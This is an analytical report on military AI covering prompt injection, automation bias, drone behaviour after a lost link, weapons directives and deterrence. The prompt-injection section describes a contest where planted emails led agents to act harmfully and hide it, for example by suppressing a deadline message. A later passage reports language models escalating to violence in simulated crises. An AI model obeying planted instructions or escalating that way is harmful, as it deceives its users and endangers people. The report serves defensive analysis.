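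The damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. A model that only writes summaries can mislead its readers, but an agent could also send messages or change files. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists a June 2025 Pentagon contract with OpenAI to develop agents for warfighting and for combining intelligence. In September 2026 an official told Vincent that GenAI.mil users could not build agents or connect the models to their inboxes. But a photograph in Vincent's article shows sailors learning to build agents in July, so any such restriction may not last.

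### How often hidden instructions work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test, a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an AI agent would read. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

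Each of the 13 models was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *INFUSE* (2026), a test from October, found a higher average of 19.6 percent, but its attacks and scoring were different, so the results are not comparable. Newer or more capable models were not always safer. The attacks succeeded 26.3 percent of the time against GPT-5, 12.6 percent against its successor GPT-5.4 and only 8.4 percent against the small GPT-5-Nano.

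The contest's scenarios were civilian, and its rules favoured the attackers. They could read the agent's whole conversation with the user, knew which action they had to trigger, and could see whether each attempt worked. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. An enemy who leaves a document for American troops to find has none of this information and may never learn whether anyone gave it to a model.

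But the enemy can leave more than one document. If each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 39 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a wording that fails once will probably fail again. But an enemy could practise on commercial models first, since Maven uses models from companies that also sell to the public. The contest's organisers found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so what works on a commercial version may also work on Maven's, though a version tuned for the military may respond differently.

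Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to ignore instructions in it and filter out suspicious phrases. David C expects these measures to make attacks harder but not stop them, and warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always reword the instruction. A stronger defence is ordinary software that limits the model's permissions. When the model reads something from an outsider, it should have no more access than that outsider. A model that reads enemy documents would then have no access to messages, files or drones.

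This would keep a planted document from launching anything, but the document could still distort the summary. That is a serious gap in a command system, because a commander may order a strike based on the summary.

### The Army's memo

A false report is easier to insert if the enemy has access to the network. In 2025 the US Army found serious weaknesses in an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others.

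On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, wrote in an internal memo about a battlefield communication system: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could open every application and see all the data, whatever their security clearance, and the system did not log what they did. One outside application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli treated the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting, undetectable access. Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes a further complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into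 the system" without proper oversight.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chiulli, who counted code flaws in other companies' applications.

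The memo was about access and software security, not deceiving AI, but the missing log matters for both. If the system doesn't record who entered a report, nobody can trace a false one or find out what else the same person entered.

The Army has since expanded the programme. In June 2026 it chose Anduril, with Palantir, to supply the shared data layer (Breaking Defense, 2026). About 10,000 soldiers took part in a July exercise built mainly around NGC2 and reported overheating equipment and unreliable connections, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army now scans the code of every application before use. During testing, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically.

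These are sensible answers to the memo, though the evidence for them comes from Army officials. They also protect only against bad software, since a code scan can't detect that a launcher described in a report is a plywood decoy.

### Do people believe the software?

Browne and Bailey write that military users sometimes trust automation blindly and sometimes reject it outright, and experiments have found both. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the problems it failed to report, while students without it missed 3 percent of those problems. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the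 instruments contradicted it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and that tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

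Neither experiment used trained officers or real command software, so the percentages may not hold in practice. The pattern is still worrying for a system that doubled its users in about eight months, because many of them probably now know a little about it. Some are also under pressure to use AI. One official told Vincent that staff aren't allowed to bring in work they haven't run through AI at least once.

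Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that armies should hold such models to established safety standards for defence systems instead of asking whether they beat the average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is convincing for prompt injection, since no competent officer would leave out a brigade because of an instruction in a captured document. The comparison with people is still useful for false evidence. The same dummy can fool a human analyst, and an army needs to know whether the software makes such mistakes more or less likely.

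### Checks that fit the time available

The Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days works out at 342 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. If one officer spent half an hour reviewing each target, the reviews would take 171 hours a day. That would require about 21 officers working eight-hour shifts, and an organisation with 100,000 Maven users can spare that many.

An officer who opens the file on the farm will see a confidence of 88 percent and two reports that agree. Unless the file also shows where the reports came from, the officer is unlikely to find the mistake in half an hour. A second officer with the same file would be of little help.

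An independent check is better, such as sending a drone with a thermal camera to see whether the launcher's engine ever warms up. If each check took two hours, checking every target would keep about 29 drones in the air day and night. Many of the 13,000 targets were probably fixed sites that didn't need this check. Suspected mobile launchers do need it, but a real one may drive away during the two hours, so commanders will be most tempted to skip the check on these targets, where mistakes are most likely.

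Tracking the origin of data is much cheaper. Each original observation gets a code number, and every report based on it carries the same number. The software then counts a drone video once, however many summaries mention it. The main obstacles are that analysts leave out references when they rewrite reports, and allies hide their sources to protect them. A random code number would help with secrecy, because it can show that two reports share a source without identifying it.

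Code numbers would not have exposed the deception of 1944, because the false reports came from separate agents and transmitters. A digital signature wouldn't have either, because it can prove that nobody has altered a photograph since the camera took it, but not that the tank in the photograph is real.

An army can combine the two methods by tracking the origin of all its information and saving independent checks for targets that rest on a single observation, or on sources that the enemy could easily have staged together. The reviewer's screen should show the number of separate observations next to the confidence score, because seeing "one video, two reports" gives an officer a reason to ask for another look that "88 percent" alone does not.

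## What happens to human oversight when the link is cut?

Human oversight of a flight ends when the link fails, and the weapon then does what its designers and crew decided in advance. If it needs a person's approval to attack, an enemy can save the target by jamming the link. If it can attack without approval, nobody can call it off when a school bus pulls up beside the target, the targeted soldiers surrender or a ceasefire begins. Better radios make link failures less frequent, but no link works every time, so somebody still has to decide beforehand what the weapon will do when it loses contact.

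### Six things a weapon can do

The ratings in this table are rough judgements for a small armed drone.

| After losing the link, the drone | Military usefulness | Risk to civilians | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to base | Low, though the army can use the drone again | Low | Low if it can find its way |
| Circles and waits for the link | Some, if the jamming stops | Low until the battery runs out | Medium |
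| Lands | None | Medium, because it leaves a live warhead behind | High |
| Destroys itself | None, though it protects secrets | Depends on what is below | Low if the charge works |
| Attacks the target a person approved | High | Low if the approval is recent | Low |
| Chooses a new target | Highest against targets that move | Highest | Low if it finds one |

Designers can combine these responses to a lost link. A drone could hold its course for a minute in case the link comes back, attack the approved target if its camera can still find it, and otherwise fly to an empty field and destroy itself. Such a drone keeps most of its usefulness against stationary targets but loses a good deal of it against moving ones, because it is forbidden to choose a new target.

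Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep chasing a selected target after losing their connection, though operators usually flew them until the final dive. It also reports that Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets by themselves, but that in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator had to make the final decision to attack. That requirement comes partly from operating procedure, so an army under heavy jamming could be tempted to drop it.

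Weapons that need no link are older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and attacks them on its own. This is less dangerous than searching for trucks, because few civilians operate anything that resembles an air-defence radar. The Turkish Kargu-2 is more troubling. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously. If it did, nobody could have stopped it from attacking a fighter who had surrendered.

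### How old is the approval?

The longer a drone flies without a link, the more out of date a person's approval of its attack becomes. A drone that loses its link 300 metres from a truck hits it about 11 seconds later. A pedestrian walks about 15 metres in that time, so the person who approved the attack knew nearly everything relevant. If the link fails 20 minutes before the attack, that person knew very little of what was relevant, because a pedestrian could by then be 1.7 kilometres away and a truck doing 50 kilometres an hour could be 17 kilometres away.

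In a harder example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 314 square kilometres.

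Under the Pentagon's definitions, a person can select a particular formation of tanks as a "specific target group", but not a particular model of tank. Recognition software can identify a tank's model, but usually not its formation. The drones would therefore be targeting a model of tank, which seems to make them autonomous weapons even though a person chose the original formation.

The danger to civilians depends heavily on where the drone searches. Suppose 5 military trucks and 95 civilian ones are on a road, and the software flags 90 percent of the military trucks and 5 percent of the civilian ones as targets. On average it flags 4.5 military trucks and 4.75 civilian ones, so more than half of the trucks it flags are civilian. To cut that share to 5 percent, the developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate twentyfold, to about 0.25 percent. The commander could get a better result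 with the existing software by confining the drone to a stretch of the front with no civilian traffic.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms with "degraded or lost communications" could attack only targets "previously selected by an authorized human operator". The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), leaves out the sentence that set this rule.

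The change is smaller than it looks. The 2012 directive allowed weapons that broke the rule if they passed a review by three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version requires a similar review for most weapons that are meant to work autonomously in at least one mode, so a drone designed to pick a new truck to attack when jammed would still need approval. But the old rule also required designers to prevent a weapon from doing this by accident, which the 2023 version covers only through its general requirements on failures.

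The current directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A jammed weapon in that position can't obtain input, so it has to stop. But losing the link doesn't trigger this rule by itself, so a drone that is still within its time and area limits may carry on.

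Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that match the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The 2012 wording was "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to the removal of the word "control", a change an official explained as a matter of technical accuracy. The new wording arguably suits jamming better, since a jammer interferes with a weapon without taking control of it.

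The directive is meant to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The 2012 version defined these as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, while the 2023 version refers to force "against" them. The new definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so Human Rights Watch's fear that it leaves out harm to things the weapon was not aiming at seems overstated. The stronger complaint is that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without saying what is appropriate or who decides. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

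The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

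The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about any revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or limit commanders' use of their judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a revised directive by early December. Congress is also working on rules, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported one step in July.

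### The talks in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and the UN wanted a binding agreement by 2026. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) described the text before the November review conference as a possible basis for such an agreement.

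The conference ended on 20 November without an agreement to start negotiating a treaty. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an expert group will keep drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether they should be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most support.

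The members have agreed only on general terms so far. Under eleven guiding principles from 2019, states should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing when they develop or buy such weapons, and should make risk assessment part of design and testing. In 2023 the expert group added that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the word the Americans prefer, with "control", the word most other states want. The agreed texts set no acceptable failure rate and give no rule for a lost link.

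Such a rule would be hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, which relies on physical measurements. Under one treaty, inspectors measured the neutrons from warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Two drones can have identical hardware, yet one returns home when jammed and the other looks for a new target. The difference may be a single software setting, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave.

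### Is the human a fail-safe?

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, argue that adversarial examples weaken the idea of meaningful human control. Their title refers to an experiment in which small changes that would not have fooled a person made software mistake a picture of a bus for an ostrich. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap projector to alter the light on a stop sign, and software read it as a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit.

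One argument for human oversight is that a commander can control a weapon only if they can predict roughly what it will do. A weapon that is predictable in tests can suddenly become unpredictable when an enemy manipulates what its sensors pick up, and no software patch removes this weakness. A person watching the scene would catch many of the mistakes, so, on this argument, armies should keep a human in the decision as a "fail-safe" and set a high standard for that person's control.

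Amoroso and colleagues add that an operator can't rely on the software's explanations either. In one study, the software still labelled a slightly altered picture of a truck correctly, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind the truck.

The argument is strongest for weapons that choose their own targets, since a pilot who locks onto a truck has already recognised it. It also holds only if the operator sees the actual video, because someone who sees only "truck, 92 percent" can't catch the mistake. It is also much harder to fool a distant drone this way, as RAND's test with the Jeep showed.

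In engineering, a fail-safe device moves to a safe state when it breaks. A train's air brakes, for example, come on if the air line bursts. Human supervision over a radio link works the opposite way, because the supervisor can no longer intervene once the link breaks. To make a weapon fail-safe in this sense, its designers have to make it stop when it loses contact with the operator, but then an enemy can stop it by jamming the link.

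The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would accept that drawback for some weapons. According to Amoroso and colleagues, its 2021 position is that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, duration, area and scale, and human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation". In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement to the November conference, the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

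The ICRC's proposals for the remaining weapons would still provide some protection under jamming, because limits on time, area and target type are set before launch and can work without a link. The protection would be weaker than with a working link, because nobody can intervene or deactivate a weapon that can't receive messages.

Amoroso and colleagues also favour a "glass box" for checking compliance afterwards. The weapon would securely record how the operators were involved in each attack, and the owner would have to hand over the record if a treaty body had good reason for suspicion. But an attack drone usually destroys its recorder on impact. The ground station could keep its part of the record, including which target the operator selected and when the link failed, but there would be no record of what the software did after that.

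### The case for letting it continue

El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a New York Times article in Spanish, reports that the ICRC opposes AI weapons, while some experts consider them safer. The best reason to agree with these experts is that the alternatives can be very inaccurate. For example, when Ukraine jammed the Russian drones attacking Kyiv, they still came down in the city.

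Unguided artillery makes the comparison clearer. If shells scatter randomly around the aim point, the share that lands within a distance *r* is:

share = 1 − 0.5^((*r* ÷ *R*)²)

*R* is the distance from the target within which half the shells land. If *R* is 100 metres, only 0.7 percent land within 10 metres, so an army would have to fire about 145 shells on average to land one that close to a truck. With terminal guidance, one or two drones would usually be enough. In a village, that could mean more than a hundred fewer explosions near homes.

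This is a good argument for letting a drone finish an attack that a person recently approved. It is a much weaker argument for a drone that chooses its own target, because even an extremely precise drone can hit the wrong truck. The comparison also assumes that the army would have fired the shells. If it would otherwise have waited, or given up because the jamming was too strong, the autonomous drone adds an attack instead of replacing a worse one. This is quite likely with cheap drones, because an army can afford to use them against targets that weren't worth 145 shells.

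### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Both sides of this argument depend on how often the software makes mistakes, which is difficult to measure in war. In an ordinary acceptance test, the buyer lists the conditions a product must handle and checks that it works in them. If it passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about:

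3 ÷ *n*

Three hundred flights without a failure suggest a failure rate below 1 percent, and 3,000 suggest one below 0.1 percent. These estimates hold only if conditions in battle resemble those in the test, and the enemy is trying to make them different. If a weapon fails in 1 percent of possible conditions and the enemy can create one of those conditions at will, the weapon could fail every time.

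Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, six vehicles, four types of camouflage and three levels of jamming make 1,440 combinations. At 300 flights each, the army would need 432,000 flights. Browne and Bailey recommend simulations and teams that try to break the system, and say an AI may need thousands of simulated sorties. Simulations are much cheaper than flights, but they include only the tricks that somebody thought to program.

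Updates create another difficulty, because the Pentagon's directive requires new tests after changes to a weapon and proof that developers can reprogram its AI quickly. An army can struggle to meet both requirements. At 20 test flights a day, 300 flights take 15 days. If developers retrain the model every week to keep up with enemy camouflage, crews will always be flying either a model that hasn't finished its tests or, if the army waits for the results, one that is out of date. Browne and Bailey warn that a system that was ready when the army fielded it can stop being ready after retraining.

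The directive also requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, or the countermeasures it is expected to face, differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. In Ukraine both change within weeks. Officials have a lot of discretion over what counts as "substantially" different, and under wartime pressure they will probably use it to avoid new reviews.

Developers can write the rules a drone follows when it loses its link as ordinary code, separate from the recognition model, so that retraining the model doesn't affect them. Testers can then check that the drone stops searching after two minutes without a target, or that it never attacks outside a set area. The time limit is more reliable, because spoofing can mislead the drone about its location.

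The time a skilled team takes to fool the recognition model is more informative than a pass or fail. DARPA's SABER programme aims to build a team that could do this kind of testing. The testers should have a copy of the drone, because the enemy will probably capture one. If they take three days to find a trick that works, and the army needs ten to retrain the model, test it and send it out, an equally skilled enemy could keep the drones vulnerable most of the time. The army could still use the drones against targets that a person has just approved, but it should switch off their ability to choose new targets.

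## What does reliance on vulnerable AI do to deterrence and escalation?

Reliance on vulnerable AI makes a crisis more dangerous when an army fights much worse without its networks and an enemy can disable them in one quick attack. Each side then has an incentive to strike first. The effect is weaker for cheap drones that can finish an attack on their own and that factories can replace in days. Most of the evidence comes from models, wargames and comparisons with older weapons, because two armies that both depend heavily on AI have not yet faced each other in a crisis.

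### The capability/vulnerability paradox

An army that shares data over networks can find and hit targets faster, but the networks are a new target for its enemy. *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) gives the example of the SA-3, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile. Its advertised chance of destroying a target rises from 50 percent with the original analogue radar to between 72 and 99 percent with a digital one. But the digital radar also receives targets from headquarters over a network, which an enemy might break into, and crews who have only used the digital display may not notice when it is wrong. Syrian air defences did not react when Israeli aircraft flew into the country in 2007, and later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut them down.

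Schneider, an American political scientist, distinguishes armies that use digital technology but can fight without it from armies that depend on it. Dependence gives both sides a reason to strike first. A weaker army expects to lose an ordinary war, so its best chance is to attack its opponent's networks before the fighting starts. The stronger army knows this, so it may start a war it would have won anyway, in order to destroy the weaker army's jammers, missiles and hackers' computers before they can be used.

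Schneider compares this to Japan's dependence on oil in 1941. Engines had made its navy powerful, but an American oil embargo threatened to immobilise the fleet, and that threat weighed heavily in the decision to attack Pearl Harbor. A cyberattack could disable a network in minutes, which leaves leaders less time to look for an alternative to attacking than Japan had as its reserves shrank over months.

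Command software such as Maven increases this dependence by replacing several separate systems with one, while terminal guidance reduces it because a drone that has locked onto its target no longer needs a link. In a later article, Schneider argues that instability comes from dependence combined with weaknesses an enemy can exploit, and that centralisation and reliance on data could make the instability worse. By that standard, Maven is more worrying than a drone with terminal guidance.

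### Striking first and striking second

Suppose two armies each have a fighting strength of 100 with their networks and 40 without. Whichever attacks first disables the other's network, and each army's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength. The army that strikes first then has a strength of 100 against 40 and a 71 percent chance of winning, compared with 29 percent if it is struck first.

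Peace may still be better than either. Count victory as 1 and defeat as 0, subtract 0.3 for the cost of fighting, and value peace at 0.5. Striking first is then worth 0.41, and being struck is worth −0.01. If *p* is the chance that the other side is about to attack, striking first pays when:

0.41 > (1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × (−0.01)

This happens when *p* is above about 17 percent. Even if neither government wants a war, both have a reason to attack if each thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other will.

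| What changes in the example | Chance of winning after striking first | Chance of winning after being struck | Striking first pays if the chance of an enemy attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 29% | 17% |
| The attack on the network works half the time | 61% | 39% | 47% |
| Each army keeps a strength of 80 without its network | 56% | 44% | 69% |
| The victim can still disable the attacker's network | 50% | 50% | Never pays |
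| War costs 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 71% | 29% | Always pays |

In the fourth row, the networks are as fragile as in the first, but nobody gains by attacking them. Fragility therefore creates an incentive to attack only if the attacker can expect to keep its own network. The third row shows Schneider's remedy of keeping manual backups and training soldiers to fight without the network. Schneider admits this is expensive and takes training time away from the more effective digital methods.

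The last row matters because AI may make war seem less risky. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports interviews with senior national security leaders, who warned that AI could make war politically easier and shorten the time for decisions. They also feared that it would normalise "riskless warfare".

Unequal armies can face the same problem. Suppose the stronger army has a strength of 100 with its network and 30 without, while the weaker has 40 and no network to lose. The weaker army has a 29 percent chance of winning an ordinary fight and a 57 percent chance if it disables the network first.

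The example also suggests why experts disagree about whether cyberattacks cause wars. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the answer depends on geopolitical conditions, and lists both a "Pressure Release" and a "Spark" among the possible mechanisms. Hacking a rival may be a substitute for fighting when each side sees a 2 percent chance of war, but the same hack may look like the start of an attack when each sees a 20 percent chance.

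### One flaw, a hundred drones

Suppose an army has 100 drones, each with an independent 10 percent chance of failing. It loses 10 on average, and the chance of losing all of them is practically zero (0.1¹⁰⁰). Now suppose they all run the same recognition model, and there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy has found a flaw that makes every one of them fail. The army still loses 10 drones on average, but it has a 10 percent chance of losing all 100. This is called common-mode failure, and an average failure rate does not reveal it.

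The obvious defence is to divide the fleet between different models. In the table, each model has an independent 10 percent chance of failing.

| Models in the fleet | Chance of losing every drone | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5% | 34% |

If an army splits 100 drones evenly between two AI models and needs 60 working drones to win, it is worse off than with one model, because losing either model leaves it with only 50. Four models are better, because losing one leaves 75 drones, but the army then has to train and update all four. The real benefit would also be smaller than this example suggests, because models trained on similar images tend to share weaknesses.

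The shared flaw may be in a support system rather than the weapon itself. Schneider describes a computer system that tracks the maintenance of F-35 fighter jets, which a US Navy team broke into undetected during a security test. Schneider warns that such an attack could ground a whole fleet if there were no manual records to fall back on.

The two sides also judge the risk of a shared flaw differently. The drones' owner sees a 10 percent risk, but an enemy that knows it has found a flaw may put its chance of success close to 100 percent.

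### Weaknesses worth hiding

A government can deter an attack by displaying its missiles, because they still work after the enemy has seen them. If it revealed a flaw it had found in the enemy's drones, the enemy would fix the flaw. Secret knowledge of a weakness is therefore of little use for deterrence, though it is valuable in a war.

Secrecy can also make both sides too confident. Suppose each of the two equal armies has secretly found a way to cut the other's strength from 100 to 40, and neither knows about the flaw in its own systems. Each expects a 71 percent chance of winning, which can't be true of both. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states can fail to reach a settlement both would prefer to war because they have private information about their strength and an incentive to misrepresent it.

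A hidden weakness may also disappear. If the owner has a 10 percent chance each month of fixing it by accident, perhaps by retraining the model, the chance that the weakness is still usable after a year is only 28 percent. In a crisis, officers who know of the weakness could argue for using it before it is gone.

The same uncertainty can make leaders cautious, because they can't test the attack on the enemy's real systems without risking discovery. If they think it will work only half the time, the example's threshold for striking first rises from 17 to 47 percent. So whether secrecy causes or prevents wars depends partly on how much leaders trust untested attacks.

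### Wargames with and without a crew

The best experimental evidence on losing uncrewed systems comes from *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022). Seven teams, made up of 28 people with military experience, acted as American military planners in a dispute between two fictional countries. One of the countries shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams heard that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three heard that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

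All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Two of the teams that lost a crew also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven would have chosen strikes regardless of which aircraft they lost, the chance that all three would be randomly assigned the loss of a crewed aircraft was 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

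Real events fit the pattern of states retaliating less forcefully for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

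The drone teams still responded to their loss. One planned to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. The games also had no live opponent, civilian leaders or players from other countries. Most importantly, each team lost only one aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks to provoke stronger responses, especially if they leave a military unable to operate. A flaw that disabled an entire fleet would do that, so the restraint in these games may not apply to common-mode failure.

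Drones may also make incidents more common. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expect no retaliation. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report on a talk by Lin-Greenberg, describes the likely result as more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. If drones made incidents five times as common but each incident a quarter as likely to lead to strikes, strikes would still become 25 percent more common.

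AI advisers could weaken the restraint that human officers showed. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons, although peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar problems. Current models may behave differently, and neither study tested a model that only advised a human commander.

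### Whose attack was it?

A government can respond sensibly to a drone only if it knows who sent it and why. Suppose 40 foreign drones cross a country's border, 39 because of jamming or spoofing and one on purpose. The government would be wrong 39 times if it treated every crossing as an attack, but would miss the real attack if it treated them all as accidents. A third country could also spoof a drone across the border to start a dispute. That is easier than steering the drone to a particular building, since almost any point across the border will do.

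Failures at home can be just as misleading. Schneider recalls that on 8 July 2015, a faulty router grounded 1,200 United Airlines flights, a software problem stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange for four hours, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s website went down. None of these was an attack, but if they had happened during a confrontation with China, many officials would probably have suspected a cyberattack.

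Investigators can often learn more from wreckage and computer logs, but this takes time. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time to respond and make failures harder to correct. Waiting a day does little harm after one drone falls in a field, but it could do great harm if the army thinks its networks are about to fail. Schneider also warns that software that automatically attacks a suspected hacker could act as a tripwire. If the software identifies the wrong country, it could create a second crisis before anyone has investigated the first.

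### Why a first strike may achieve little

Cheap drones make a poor target for a surprise attack. Ukraine was building about 5,500 a day in 2024, so it could have replaced 10,000 of them in about two days. Centralised systems are much more tempting targets. In 2016, the US Air Force's main network for processing intelligence had only 12 centres, which would take years to replace.

Mass production helps less against a software flaw, because new drones have the same flaw until the developers fix it. If an army could replace its drones in two days but needed two weeks to retrain their model, the attacker's advantage would last two weeks.

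The temporary advantage from a cyberattack may not be worth a war. In a letter to the journal *International Security*, Lindsay summarises the political scientist Erik Gartzke's argument that cyberwar has limited political use. If an army's network recovers after two days, the attacker gains little unless its troops have used the time to seize something they can hold. By this logic, a government should worry most about an attack on its networks when enemy troops are already near the border.

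A country's vulnerability can reassure its rival. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. Each stayed open to nuclear retaliation, so neither could expect to survive a war it started. Some researchers think the vulnerability of AI projects could reassure rivals in a similar way.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on sabotage. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that controlled such a system might be able to overpower every rival, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. The paper argues that rivals would therefore disable a threatening project before it succeeded, and calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

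Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that begins with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants come next, followed by missile strikes and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exists. Putting a data centre deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders or hackers could still damage the project.

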